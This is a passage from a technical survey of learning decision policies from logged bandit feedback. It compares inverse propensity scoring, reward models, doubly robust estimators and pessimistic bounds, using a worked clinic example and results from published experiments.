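Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic problem with two actions. Each context is a list of ten random numbers, the reward of each action is a linear function of them plus a little noise, and the logging policy is uniformly random. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on 100 rows and tested them on another 500 contexts. About half of the rewards are negative, but the linear functions have only positive coefficients, so the two rewards tend to rise and fall together and have the same sign in roughly three quarters of contexts. By the lemma, the IPS objective is unstable in all of those contexts.

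The first experiment measured instability by keeping the contexts and rewards fixed, redrawing the logged actions 20 times, and training a new network on each version. The policies learned with IPS differed greatly on the test contexts, although the best policy was the same every time. Policies based on reward models hardly changed. During training, the IPS estimate also rose far above the highest value any policy could reach.

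The second experiment used 50 separate datasets and compared each learner with one trained on full feedback. IPS had a substantial bandit error, whereas the reward model had almost none. These results go beyond the two theorems because they show that IPS can perform poorly on new contexts with a learner much more flexible than the nearest-neighbour rule. With only 100 rows, however, they do not show whether the error persists as the log grows.

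In a larger test, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 photographs and their ten labels, as Joachims and colleagues had for BanditNet, with a reward of 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. They trained a ResNet-18 network with each of two baselines. Subtracting a baseline of −0.1 changes the rewards to 1.1 and 0.1, which makes the objective unstable, while subtracting 0.1 changes them to 0.9 and −0.1, which makes it stable. The policies rank in the same order by true value under both baselines.

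With a uniformly random logging policy, about 4,500 of the 45,000 training images have the right label in the log. In the unstable version, these rows have a coefficient of 1.1/0.1 = 11 and the others have a coefficient of 1. A small model that cannot fit every row would favour the right labels. A network that fits every row copies all 45,000 labels whatever their coefficients, so it gets about 10% of the training images right.

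The unstable version had by far the most bandit error and the reward model had the least. On a second log, from the hand-written logging policy that Joachims and colleagues had used, the stable version did about as well as the reward model. Each method had only one run, but the two versions of IPS differ only in the baseline, so comparing them isolates the effect of stability quite well. Stopping training early might have helped the unstable version by keeping the network from fitting every row, which amounts to using a smaller policy class.

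### Why classification benchmarks hid the problem

Most earlier experiments used logs simulated from labelled datasets, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for any other. Exactly one action then has a positive reward in every context, and by the lemma, a weighted objective can be stable only in this case. BanditNet's success on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform on problems such as the clinic's, where both actions often succeed.

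This explanation does not cover every earlier test. In Swaminathan and Joachims's POEM experiments, an action was a set of labels, and a partly correct set earned partial credit. Many actions therefore had positive rewards after rescaling, which made the objective unstable. The policies they trained were much simpler than a deep network, which probably limited the effect of this instability.

Simulating logs in this way remains common. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, calls it the standard protocol and uses it to train language models to classify text, with a reward model and rewards of 0 and 1. In some of the logs, Yuan flips a known share of the rewards. These errors would remove the protection from an IPS learner, since some wrong answers would then receive a reward of 1. Yuan did not train a CRM policy, so the experiments do not compare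 CRM with reward modelling.

### Does the lower bound extend to neural networks?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues conjecture that a result like the one for nearest neighbours also holds for richer models such as neural networks, but could not prove it. They argue that the bound on the logged contexts applies to any interpolating class, so a network would need a strong tendency towards the right kind of solution to do well on new contexts despite doing badly on the logged ones. Their experiments suggest that this tendency is not strong enough in real networks.

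Another of their theorems connects the conjecture to a better-studied problem, training classifiers on wrong labels. Suppose the better action earns 0.9 and the worse one earns 0.1, and the logging policy picks them 90% and 10% of the time, respectively. Dividing each reward by its propensity gives 1 in both cases. The IPS estimate then measures how often a policy agrees with the log, so maximising it is equivalent to training a classifier on labels that are wrong 10% of the time. The same construction works for any error rate below one half.

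Later work shows that the harm from fitting wrong labels can depend on the number of input dimensions. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer when the true label is the same for every input and a share p of the training labels is wrong. If the input is a single number, a network that fits every training label keeps making mistakes on new inputs however large the training set is, and for large training sets its error rate lies between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p. If the number of input dimensions grows fast enough with the size of the training set, the network still fits every wrong label, but under further assumptions its error rate on new inputs shrinks towards zero. In the paper's experiments, the transition between these two outcomes was gradual.

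Harel (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proves that deep networks whose weights take only two values also have a lasting error when the wrong labels are independent of the inputs.

These results suggest that, for logged decisions, the conjecture is true in some settings and false in others. If contexts are low-dimensional, a network that copies every logged action would still have regret even as the log grows. If contexts are high-dimensional, it could copy every mistake in the log and still choose correctly for nearly every new person, provided the logging policy usually chose well. This is an inference, because Kornowski and colleagues proved their results for networks trained with the logistic or exponential loss, not for policies trained with IPS.

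The escape does not extend to a log made by coin toss, because the logged actions contain no information about which action is better. If all rewards are positive, they influence training only through the size of each row's coefficient, r/π₀. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights of this kind matter early in the training of a deep network but gradually lose their effect if the network can separate the training data. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that all the evidence for the weights losing their effect comes from losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss. If the coefficients in a policy network lost their effect completely, so would the rewards, and the network would learn only to imitate the coin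 tosses.

### Comparing each outcome with similar patients

Biostatisticians noticed the copying problem independently. In *outcome weighted learning*, a method for learning treatment rules from clinical trials, a classifier predicts the treatment each patient received, and patients with better outcomes count for more. Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues observed in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules* (2015) that when outcomes are never negative, the resulting rule tends to match the assigned treatments, especially if it comes from a rich class of functions. There is no reason to match these treatments, because the trial assigns them at random.

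Their remedy is to subtract from each patient's outcome an estimate of the average of the expected outcomes under the two treatments. A patient who did better than this estimate is then evidence for the treatment received, and one who did worse is evidence for the other. In the worked example, this gives the baselines of 0.8 and 0.2 that solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable kernel, their method finds the best rule as the sample grows. However, their learner penalises complicated rules, so it does not fit every row separately.

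Noise in the outcomes would make this remedy fail for an interpolating class. Suppose the clinic's records distinguish every patient, and the clinic subtracts the correct baselines, 0.40 for severe cases and 0.85 for mild ones. The residual is then positive for every patient who recovered and negative for every other patient, whatever treatment they received. The learned policy therefore repeats the doctors' decision for patients who recovered and reverses it for the rest. It treats 52% of severe patients and 27% of mild ones, and its value on the logged patients is about 0.62, compared with 0.70 for the best policy and 0.645 for the doctors' own decisions.

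Liu and colleagues present their method, which allows only actions that the log contains for similar patients, as an answer to the negative result of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. The method mainly addresses the opposite error to copying, which is avoiding the logged actions of patients who did badly. They prove that if a policy's probabilities change only slowly from one patient to the next, the restriction keeps the total weight around each logged patient above a minimum. The restriction sets no maximum and always allows the logged action, so a policy that copies every row satisfies it. The assumption of slow change does limit copying, but an interpolating class does not satisfy that assumption.

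Liu and colleagues' experiments do show that policy learning can outperform reward prediction. They simulated brain tumour treatment as a sequence of 30 monthly decisions, which is harder to model than a single decision. Two methods that predict future rewards scored 14 and 20 out of 100, while the neural-network version of Norm-POEM scored 77. Both reward-based methods assume that a patient's current record includes everything in the history that affects later outcomes, but here the record left some of it out. When Liu and colleagues added the missing information and made the rewards depend only on the current record, the two methods scored 83 and 100, and Norm-POEM scored 63.

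The advantage that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found for reward models in their experiments also depends on favourable conditions. They assume that the log contains the exact propensities, that every action had a reasonable chance of being chosen in every context, and that there is no hidden confounder. They also assume that the model class is large enough to contain the true reward function, and say that policy learning may do better when the class is too small to contain it.

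## Reward models and doubly robust learning

The main alternative to weighting the logged data is to predict rewards. In the *direct method*, the learner fits a reward model Q̂(a, x) to the logged data by regression, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward for each new person. This needs no propensities. In the clinic example, a model that averages the outcomes in each cell of the table predicts that treatment helps both severe and mild patients, so the learned policy is to treat everyone, which is the best policy.

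### From prediction error to regret

Accurate predictions guarantee a good policy, provided the logging policy gave every action a fair chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove this for logs in which every propensity is at least τ. If π̂ is the policy that acts greedily on Q̂, and π* is the best of all policies, then

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ (2/√τ) √( E[ (Q̂(A, X) − Q(A, X))² ] )

E averages over new contexts and actions drawn in the same way as those in the log, so the second square root is the model's root mean squared error in predicting average rewards. The proof has three steps.

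1. In a given context, let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest prediction. Choosing â costs Q(a*, x) − Q(â, x). Since the prediction for â is at least as high as the one for a*, this cost is at most the prediction error at a* plus the prediction error at â.
2. A mean absolute error never exceeds a root mean squared error. Averaged over contexts, the regret is therefore at most the sum of two root mean squared errors, one over the actions of π* and one over those of π̂.
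3. Either policy picks an action with probability at most 1, and the logging policy picked it with probability at least τ. Moving from the logged actions to a policy's own actions can thus multiply the mean squared error by at most 1/τ, and its square root by 1/√τ.

With τ = 0.1, as in the clinic, the bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.05 only if the typical prediction error is below 0.008. But this bound depends less strongly on τ than the bound for IPS over a finite policy class, which is proportional to 1/τ.

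The bound does not depend on the size of the model class, so a policy built on a very large network has low regret whenever the network predicts well on new data, even if it fits every training row. Brandfonbrener and colleagues list theorems of this kind for linear regression with more parameters than rows, certain kernel methods and infinitely wide networks, all of which assume some regularity in the true reward function. Another theorem covers the nearest-neighbour rule when rewards contain no noise. In the same setting, the rule trained with IPS keeps a regret of Δ/2 however much data it is trained on.

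That last result changes when outcomes are noisy. Suppose the clinic predicts each outcome from the single most similar patient who got the same action, and has so many records that this patient always has the same severity. Every prediction is then 0 or 1. If the clinic breaks ties by coin toss, it treats 60% of severe patients and 55% of mild ones, and 63.8% of patients recover, just under the 64.5% that the doctors achieve. More records don't help, although averaging over many similar patients would. A learner that saw the nearest patient's outcomes under both actions would do equally badly if those outcomes were independent, so the problem is estimation error, not bandit error. Reward models avoid the copying problem, but how well they work depends on the quality of the regression.

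### Wrong models and rare actions

A reward model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters gives the true reward function. Dudík and colleagues fitted linear models to nine public classification datasets and found that the direct method's value estimates were far more biased than those from IPS. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) compared learned policies in simulations where some rewards were missing. Policies based on regression did significantly worse in every scenario than those based on IPS or doubly robust estimates, and the paper attributes this to bias in the regression.

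A wrong reward model can still lead to the right actions, because only the way its predictions rank the actions matters. In the clinic, the true benefit of treatment is 0.2 for severe patients and 0.1 for mild ones. A model that assumes treatment helps both groups equally would estimate the benefit at 0.15 for everyone. That estimate is wrong for every patient, but the clinic would still correctly treat them all.

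Errors about rarely logged actions are more dangerous. Treated mild patients make up 5% of the clinic's rows. If the model predicts a recovery rate of 0.7 for them instead of 0.9, its mean squared error rises by only 0.002, but the clinic stops treating mild patients, who are half of its patients. Dudík and colleagues point out that the analyst usually fits the model without knowing which policy it will be used for, so it may be accurate mainly on cases that don't matter for that policy.

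### Blaming the action for the context

In online advertising, the chance of a click can vary a hundredfold with the user and the page, while a good recommendation typically less than doubles it compared with an average one (Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues at Criteo, *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification*, 2025). A regression on such data mostly fits the effect of the context. Because past policies matched actions to contexts, the regression can easily attribute the effect of a context to the action chosen in it.

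The simplest case is a model that lacks a variable the logging policy used. Suppose the clinic logs its propensities but must omit severity from its reward model, perhaps for privacy. The model then predicts the misleading raw averages, 0.54 with treatment and 0.75 without, so the clinic treats nobody. IPS with the logged propensities would still favour treating everyone.

The same error can occur when the model includes every variable. Regressions with many variables usually penalise large coefficients to avoid fitting noise. *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) showed that such penalties can bias an estimated treatment effect by shrinking the coefficients of the other variables too far, and called this bias *regularisation-induced confounding*. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) warns that the bias can be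 extreme even when analysts have measured every confounder and the model is correct.

*Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference* (2025) gives a formula for the bias when the penalty applies to every coefficient except the treatment's. With one other variable, here severity, it reduces to

bias = (difference in severity between treated and untreated) × (coefficient of severity) × (share of that coefficient removed by the penalty)

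In the clinic, 90% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients are severe cases, so the first factor is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The coefficient of severity is −0.45. A penalty that halves this coefficient produces a bias of 0.8 × (−0.45) × 0.5 = −0.18, which changes the estimate from a benefit of 0.15 to a harm of 0.03. Few analysts would penalise a single well-measured variable so heavily, but a system with thousands of context features has to shrink many of their coefficients. With a fixed set of features and a fixed penalty, the bias approaches zero as the log grows.

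Gilotte and colleagues avoid modelling the context's effect. Their method, for rewards of 0 or 1, keeps only the rows that ended in success. For each row, it draws a second action from the logging policy in the same context. It then trains a classifier to tell the real actions from the redrawn ones. The learned policy takes the action that the classifier scores highest.

To see why this works, write q(x) for the overall success rate in context x under the logging policy. Among the successes in that context, action a appears with frequency π₀(a | x) Q(a, x)/q(x). Among the redrawn actions, its frequency is π₀(a | x). The propensity cancels, so the ideal classifier's score is

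Q(a, x) / ( Q(a, x) + q(x) )

Since q(x) is the same for every action, the scores rank actions by their expected reward. In the clinic, the method gives the right answer even without severity as a feature. Of the 645 patients who recovered, 270 had received treatment, whereas redrawing their treatments from the doctors' propensities gives 256.5 on average. Treatment is slightly more common among the real actions than chance would produce, so the classifier favours it. (The ranking result itself covers only classifiers that use the full context.)

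In simulations with strong context effects, the reward model stopped improving. Its average normalised reward was 0.76 with 10,000 rows and 0.84 with 500,000, while the new method rose from 0.71 to 0.92. An IPS learner did best at every size, rising from 0.82 to 0.96. Gilotte and colleagues also ran a live test on the design of banner adverts. When they removed some context features, a reward model got 92–95% as many clicks as the full production model, and their method got 98–99%. With all the features, their method got about 0.5% more clicks than the production model. The recovery with fewer features is good evidence that confounding, rather than missing information, caused most of the reward model's lost clicks.

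When a log has several actions for the same context, a regression can cancel the context's effect by subtracting one reward from another. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting rewards with predicting the difference between two rewards in the same context. It constructs a case where predicting rewards keeps leading to bad choices as the number of contexts grows, while predicting differences finds the best policy. For linear models, neither method is always better, because taking differences removes bias but can add noise. In a test that chose among a language model's responses, predicting differences reduced regret by 10–24% when each prompt had 512 scored responses. Most logs record only one action per context, so this method often can't be used.

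### The doubly robust estimator

An analyst who has both a reward model and propensities can use the second to correct the first. The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the model's prediction for the candidate policy and adds the importance-weighted errors that the model makes on logged rows:

V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) Q̂(a, xᵢ) + ŵᵢ ( rᵢ − Q̂(aᵢ, xᵢ) ) ]

The weight ŵᵢ is π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/p̂(aᵢ | xᵢ), where p̂ is the estimated propensity. Setting Q̂ to zero gives IPS, and setting the weights to zero gives the direct method.

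To find the bias, treat Q̂ and p̂ as fixed before the analyst looks at the log, and write ρ for the ratio of the true propensity to the estimated one, π₀(a | X)/p̂(a | X). The average contribution of a row is

(1) E[ Σₐ π(a | X) Q̂(a, X) + Σₐ π₀(a | X) × (π(a | X) / p̂(a | X)) × (Q(a, X) − Q̂(a, X)) ]

(2) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) ( Q̂(a, X) + ρ (Q(a, X) − Q̂(a, X)) ) ]

(3) = V(π) + E[ Σₐ π(a | X) (1 − ρ) (Q̂(a, X) − Q(a, X)) ]

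The last term is the bias, and it contains the product of two errors. The first is zero when the propensities are right, because ρ is then 1, and the second is zero when the reward model is right. The bias therefore vanishes if either component is right, even if the other is wrong. The table shows the expected estimates for "treat everyone", whose true value is 0.70, when the clinic leaves severity out of the propensities, the reward model or both.

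| Severity left out of | Direct method | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reward model | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Propensities | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Hess and colleagues point out that all three methods assume unconfoundedness, so any clinic that had recorded neither severity nor propensities would get the results in the last row.

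Small errors in both components also do little harm. If every prediction is 0.1 too high and ρ is 0.9 everywhere, the direct method is off by 0.1, IPS by 0.07 and the doubly robust estimator by 0.01. Large errors can make the correction harmful. If the clinic estimates the chance of treatment for mild patients as 0.02 instead of 0.1, ρ is 5, and the correction turns any error in the model's predictions for these patients into one four times as large with the opposite sign.

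The estimator also has lower variance than IPS when the reward model captures part of the reward, because the weights then multiply smaller numbers. With 1,000 rows and correct propensities, the standard error for "treat everyone" is 0.065 for IPS and 0.025 for the doubly robust estimator with the correct reward model. The reward model that lacks severity still reduces it to 0.035, so even a bad model can be worth including.

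Dudík and colleagues tested this on their nine datasets, using uniformly random logging and known propensities. The doubly robust estimator was as unbiased as IPS and more precise. With two very different learning algorithms, policies trained on it also made substantially fewer errors than policies trained on IPS. They left the direct method out of the policy-training comparison because its value estimates had been poor, but a method with poor value estimates may still choose actions well.

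### Cross-fitting and a guarantee for observational data

The algebra above requires the reward model to be independent of the rows it is applied to. If the analyst trains it on those same rows, its errors there are too small, and the correction removes only part of the model's error. *Cross-fitting* avoids this without discarding data. The analyst divides the log into, say, five parts, and for each part trains the reward and propensity models on the other four. Every row then contributes to the estimate, using models trained without it.

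Athey and Wager build a policy learner on this, in work published in 2021 as *Policy Learning with Observational Data*. With two actions, each row gets a score that estimates the benefit of treatment:

Γᵢ = Q̂(1, xᵢ) − Q̂(0, xᵢ) ± ( rᵢ − Q̂(aᵢ, xᵢ) ) / p̂(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The sign is plus for treated patients and minus for untreated ones. The learner then solves a weighted classification problem. It picks the policy in the class that does best at treating patients with positive scores and not treating those with negative scores, weighting each patient by the absolute size of their score.

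Their theorem says that for a large enough log,

E[regret] ≤ C √( d S / n )

where C is a constant, S measures the variance of the scores, and d is the *VC dimension* of the policy class, the largest number of contexts to which the class can assign the two actions in every possible way. (If the rewards have almost no noise, there is an extra logarithmic factor.) The theorem assumes overlap and, for an ordinary log, unconfoundedness, but the propensities can be estimates. Kitagawa and Tetenov had already proved a 1/√n rate for IPS with known propensities. With estimated ones, their bound generally shrinks more slowly.

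Estimated propensities are good enough here because the bias formula multiplies the reward model's error by the error in the inverse-propensity weights. If both errors typically shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than 1/√n and soon becomes smaller than the chance error any method would face. One model can learn more slowly if the other learns faster. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) relies on the same trade-off. In a simulated home-visiting programme, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that doubly robust learning kept regret low when either model was wrong, but did not improve the rate at which regret fell.

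The theorem places no limit on the complexity of the reward and propensity models, so they can be neural networks if they predict accurately enough. But the policy class's VC dimension, d, must grow more slowly than √n. For decision trees, this means roughly that the number of leaves must also grow more slowly than √n. An interpolating class has a VC dimension of at least n, so √(d/n) never shrinks. The guarantee also holds only for logs beyond some unknown size, and only if the learner finds the exact best policy in the class, which can be a hard optimisation problem.

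Bibaut, Zenati and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Natural Policy Gradients*, relax the limit on the policy class. They learn a first policy on one part of the data, use a second part to estimate a path along which it should improve, and use a third to decide how far along the path to go. The last step searches over one number instead of a whole class. Regret can then shrink like 1/√n for much richer classes, provided that the error in the estimated direction of improvement, multiplied by the policy's remaining distance from the best one, is small enough. The method can therefore use a rich policy class if rewards are easy to learn.

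### What interpolation does to the correction

Suppose now that the reward model fits every logged row exactly and the analyst does not use cross-fitting. Then Q̂(aᵢ, xᵢ) = rᵢ for every row, so every correction is ŵᵢ × 0 = 0 and

V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) Q̂(a, xᵢ)

This is the direct method. As Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out, an interpolating policy class then picks the action with the highest predicted reward for each row. The formula no longer includes the propensities, so it no longer protects against a wrong reward model.

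Cross-fitting restores the correction, but in an interpolating policy class it also brings back the instability of weighted objectives. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with a perfect reward model. Action 1 always earns 0, while action 2 earns 1 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of −0.5. The logging policy picks each action half the time. When it picks action 2 and the reward is 1, the estimated reward for action 2 in that row is −0.5 + 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 2.5, so the learner chooses action 2. This happens in a quarter of the rows, with a regret of 0.5 each time, so the average regret on the logged contexts is 0.125. Acting greedily on the same reward model would have given zero regret.

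The clinic would have the same trouble if its records distinguished every patient. Even with perfect reward and propensity models, a policy that follows the sign of every score repeats the doctors' decision if the patient recovered and reverses it otherwise. This is the same policy that the correct baselines produced in the previous section. If the policy had to make one decision for all severe patients and one for all mild patients, the average scores would be 0.2 and 0.1, so it would treat everyone.

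### Choosing between them

The choice of method therefore depends first on the policy class. If the policy has to be a deep network that can fit every row, acting greedily on a reward model is the safer choice, provided there is good reason to trust its predictions for rarely logged actions. If a short decision tree or similarly simple rule is enough, cross-fitted doubly robust learning has the stronger case. It doesn't need a correct reward model when the log contains propensities, and it still has a guarantee when the log doesn't contain them. If propensities are logged but the rewards can't be predicted, the reward model adds little, and IPS with a variance penalty does nearly as well as doubly robust learning.

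Researchers make a similar distinction in the online version of the problem, where the learner chooses actions as it goes. Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, note that methods based on reward models assume that the model class contains the true rewards. With this assumption, they learn faster when the best action is usually clearly better than the rest. Methods that search a policy class directly don't need the assumption, but had lacked this speed-up. Girard and colleagues obtain it for policy classes of limited complexity, using clipped IPS and a variance penalty much like CRM's.

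Practical considerations often favour reward models anyway. Gilotte and colleagues note that reward models need only standard software, tend to be more stable than IPS, and make it easy to adjust how much a system explores. They also had a reason to be wary of IPS after training a policy on Criteo's banner system. The policy looked clearly better than the production model on held-out data, but its live results did not match the estimate. They suspect that showing one banner slightly changes how the user responds to later ones, which violates the assumption that decisions are separate, but they could not explain why this would hurt IPS more than the other methods.

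## Pessimistic objectives with tighter bounds

*Pessimism* means ranking policies by a lower confidence bound on their value instead of by the estimated value. CRM introduced the idea to learning from logs, and later methods kept it but changed the bound. Some of the new bounds are far tighter for a small policy class. The improvement is smaller for a network that can fit every row, because each bound still includes a measure of the policy class's complexity.

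### Why the log only needs to cover the best policy

Let L(π) be a lower bound on V(π) that holds, with high probability, for every policy in the class at once. The learner picks π̂, the policy with the highest lower bound. With π_Π for the best policy in the class, as before,

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π_Π)

The first step holds because the bound is valid, and the second because no policy has a higher bound than π̂. Therefore

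regret(π̂) ≤ V(π_Π) − L(π_Π)

Suppose L(π) is an estimate of a policy's value minus a margin m(π), and no estimate is wrong by more than its margin. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximising L then gives regret of at most 2m(π_Π), where π_Π is the best policy in the class. This bound depends only on the best policy's margin, so estimates for other policies can be very inaccurate as long as their margins are large enough to cover the errors. Maximising the estimate itself only guarantees regret of at most twice the largest margin in the class, because it may select the policy with the worst estimate.

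In the earlier example with 101 rules, the best rule had a standard error of 0.017 and the other hundred each had a standard error of 0.065. If the errors are normally distributed, margins of four standard errors hold for all the rules at once with probability above 99%. The pessimistic learner's regret is then guaranteed to be at most 0.14, and the other learner's at most 0.52.

The same argument works with any policy π in place of the best one, so the learned policy's value is at least V(π) − 2m(π) for every π in the class. This helps when the log covers the best policy poorly. With 1,000 rows from the clinic, "treat everyone" only bounds the regret by 0.52. "Treat severe only" has a value 0.05 lower but a much smaller margin, so it bounds the regret by 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.19.

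CRM's own bound doesn't quite have this property. Its last term grows with the clipping threshold M and is the same for every policy, so the guarantee is weaker for a class that needs a high threshold, even if the best policy has small weights. Lowering the threshold shrinks this term but biases the estimates.

### Learning without uniform overlap

Many guarantees for policy learning assume *uniform overlap*, the stronger form of overlap in which no propensity falls below a fixed constant. Jin and colleagues drop this assumption for deterministic policies and known propensities. They use a doubly robust or IPS estimate without clipping and subtract β times a measure of coverage, whose main component is

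(1/n) √( Σᵢ 1 / π₀(π(xᵢ) | xᵢ) )

This quantity depends on the propensities of the actions the policy would choose, not on the rewards. With 1,000 rows, it is 0.075 for "treat everyone" and 0.033 for "treat severe only". The full measure is the largest of this quantity and two related ones.

If the best policy's actions all had a propensity of at least c, regret shrinks like √(d/(cn)), up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the *Natarajan dimension*, which extends the VC dimension to more than two actions. An earlier bound, for learners that maximise the estimate, uses the smallest propensity of any action instead of c. If treatment harmed mild patients, the clinic's best policy would be "treat severe only", and c would be 0.9 however rarely the doctors had treated mild patients. In the actual clinic, the best policy is to treat everyone, so c is 0.1 and the new bound has no advantage.

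The theorem's constants are large. For the clinic's four policies, the theorem requires a β of about 67 with 1,000 rows, and its bound on regret falls below 1 only after about 145,000 rows. Jin and colleagues used cross-validation in their experiments to choose β from values no higher than 15, so the theorem does not cover the policies they tested.

The simplest simulation has five actions and no contexts. When the best action made up 90% of the log and the second-best 1%, the unpenalised learner often missed the best action and the pessimistic one usually found it. When the best action made up 10% and a nearly equal one 80%, the pessimistic learner tended to choose the nearly equal one. When each action made up 20%, the two learners did about equally well. Pessimism also helped on many of 33 classification datasets, with logs simulated from an algorithm that explores less as it learns, especially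 when exploration could fall quickly. But in simulations where coverage of the good actions was intermittent, a large penalty made results worse.

The method needs exact propensities, so for now it can't be used on most records of human decisions. Jin and colleagues expect using estimated ones to be difficult, since actions with tiny propensities rarely appear in the log.

### A penalty that standard software can handle

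CRM's variance penalty is not a sum over rows, and in general it only works with policies that a learner can adjust by following gradients. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, replace it with β times

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) / π₀(a | xᵢ)

which is large for policies that favour rarely logged actions. For a deterministic policy, its expected value equals the mean squared weight, so it is 5.56 for "treat everyone" and 1.11 for "treat severe only". Any β above about 0.011 puts "treat severe only" ahead.

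The IPS estimate and this penalty are both sums over rows and linear in the policy's probabilities, so the learner can give every action in every row a score. In terms of rewards, the logged action scores (rᵢ − β)/π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) and any other action a scores −β/π₀(a | xᵢ). Finding the policy with the highest total score is *cost-sensitive classification*, a standard problem in which each possible answer has its own cost. One call to an existing routine solves it, and the policy can be a decision tree or anything else the routine can train. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than CRM's, because the penalty overstates the variance, and the guarantee still contains the logarithm of the number of policies.

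Wang and colleagues simulated logs from four classification datasets under 24 sets of conditions. Their penalty improved on the unpenalised learner by a median of 11.7%, and was at least as good in nearly every case. CRM's variance penalty improved on it by a median of 19.1% where it could be applied, but their implementation ran about ten times slower.

Some of the improvement may come from the scale of the rewards. The paper uses losses between 0 and 1, and without rescaling, IPS favours policies that avoid the logged actions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty also helped learners that used a doubly robust estimate, which fills in the missing rewards. On one dataset, the penalty reduced the average loss from 0.455 to 0.316 with IPS and from 0.431 to 0.315 with the doubly robust estimate.

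### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, started from a bound that covers many ways of shrinking weights and looked for the estimator that makes it tightest. For rewards between 0 and 1, the result is

V̂_λ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/λ) log( 1 + λ wᵢ rᵢ )

Here λ is the amount of smoothing, not the strength of CRM's penalty. The table shows what a row with a reward of 1 contributes.

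| λ | Weight of 2 | Weight of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain IPS) | 2.00 | 100.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 69.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 4.6 |

Clipping at 10 would turn weights of 100 and 1,000 into the same number, while smoothing with λ = 0.1 keeps them distinct, at 24 and 46. When λ is small, a row contributes about wr − (λ/2)(wr)², so the estimator already penalises large weighted rewards, much as CRM penalises variance.

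The lower bound has a short proof.

1. The rows are independent and wr has a mean of V(π). The product of all the factors 1 + λwᵢrᵢ therefore has a mean of (1 + λV(π))ⁿ, which is at most exp(λnV(π)).
2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the product is at most exp(λnV(π))/δ.
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by λn gives

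V(π) ≥ V̂_λ(π) − log(1/δ) / (λn)

The proof needs no cap on the weights. To make the bound hold for all N candidate policies at once, we replace 1/δ with N/δ. The subtracted term is the same for every policy, so the learner picks the policy with the highest V̂_λ.

The table compares the guaranteed value of "treat everyone" under this bound and under the CRM bound, with the clinic's four policies, δ = 0.05 and λ = 1/√n. The policy's true value is 0.70.

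| Rows | CRM bound | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.02 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Sakhi and colleagues found a similar difference on a classification dataset. With 256 rows, their bound was 36% away from the true value and a bound of the CRM type was 92% away. With 16,384 rows, the gaps were 3.5% and 13.8%. *Implicit exploration*, a rival method that adds a constant to every propensity, was almost as tight as their bound, with gaps of 37% and 4.1%.

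They also used each method to choose among four policies, including the logging policy, in 110 simulated cases. Choosing by plain IPS or self-normalised estimates sometimes led to a policy worse than the logging policy. The pessimistic methods never did this, and among them logarithmic smoothing found the best policy most often. The bound requires non-negative rewards, so it doesn't extend directly to doubly robust estimates, whose corrections can be negative.

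### From the size of the class to the distance from a prior

For infinite classes, London and Sandler replace the covering number with a different measure of complexity. They treat a policy as a probability distribution Q over deterministic rules. To make a decision, the system draws a rule from Q and follows it. Before looking at the rewards, the analyst fixes another distribution P, the *prior*. The *PAC-Bayesian* theorem then gives a lower bound for every Q at once, at a price that depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P). In terms of rewards, with probability at least 1 − δ,

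V(π_Q) ≥ V̂_τ(π_Q) − √( 2 (1/τ − V̂_τ(π_Q)) K / (τ(n − 1)) ) − 2K / (τ(n − 1))

where K = KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ), and V̂_τ is the IPS estimate with propensities below τ raised to τ. For an estimate of 0.70 from 100,000 rows, with τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed value is 0.53 if the divergence is 0 and 0.22 if it is 100. Above about 215, the guarantee is negative.

London and Sandler apply this to softmax policies with D parameters. Q is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² for each parameter, and P has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², with σ² no larger than σ₀². Then

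KL(Q‖P) ≤ ‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ₀²) + (D/2) log(σ₀²/σ²)

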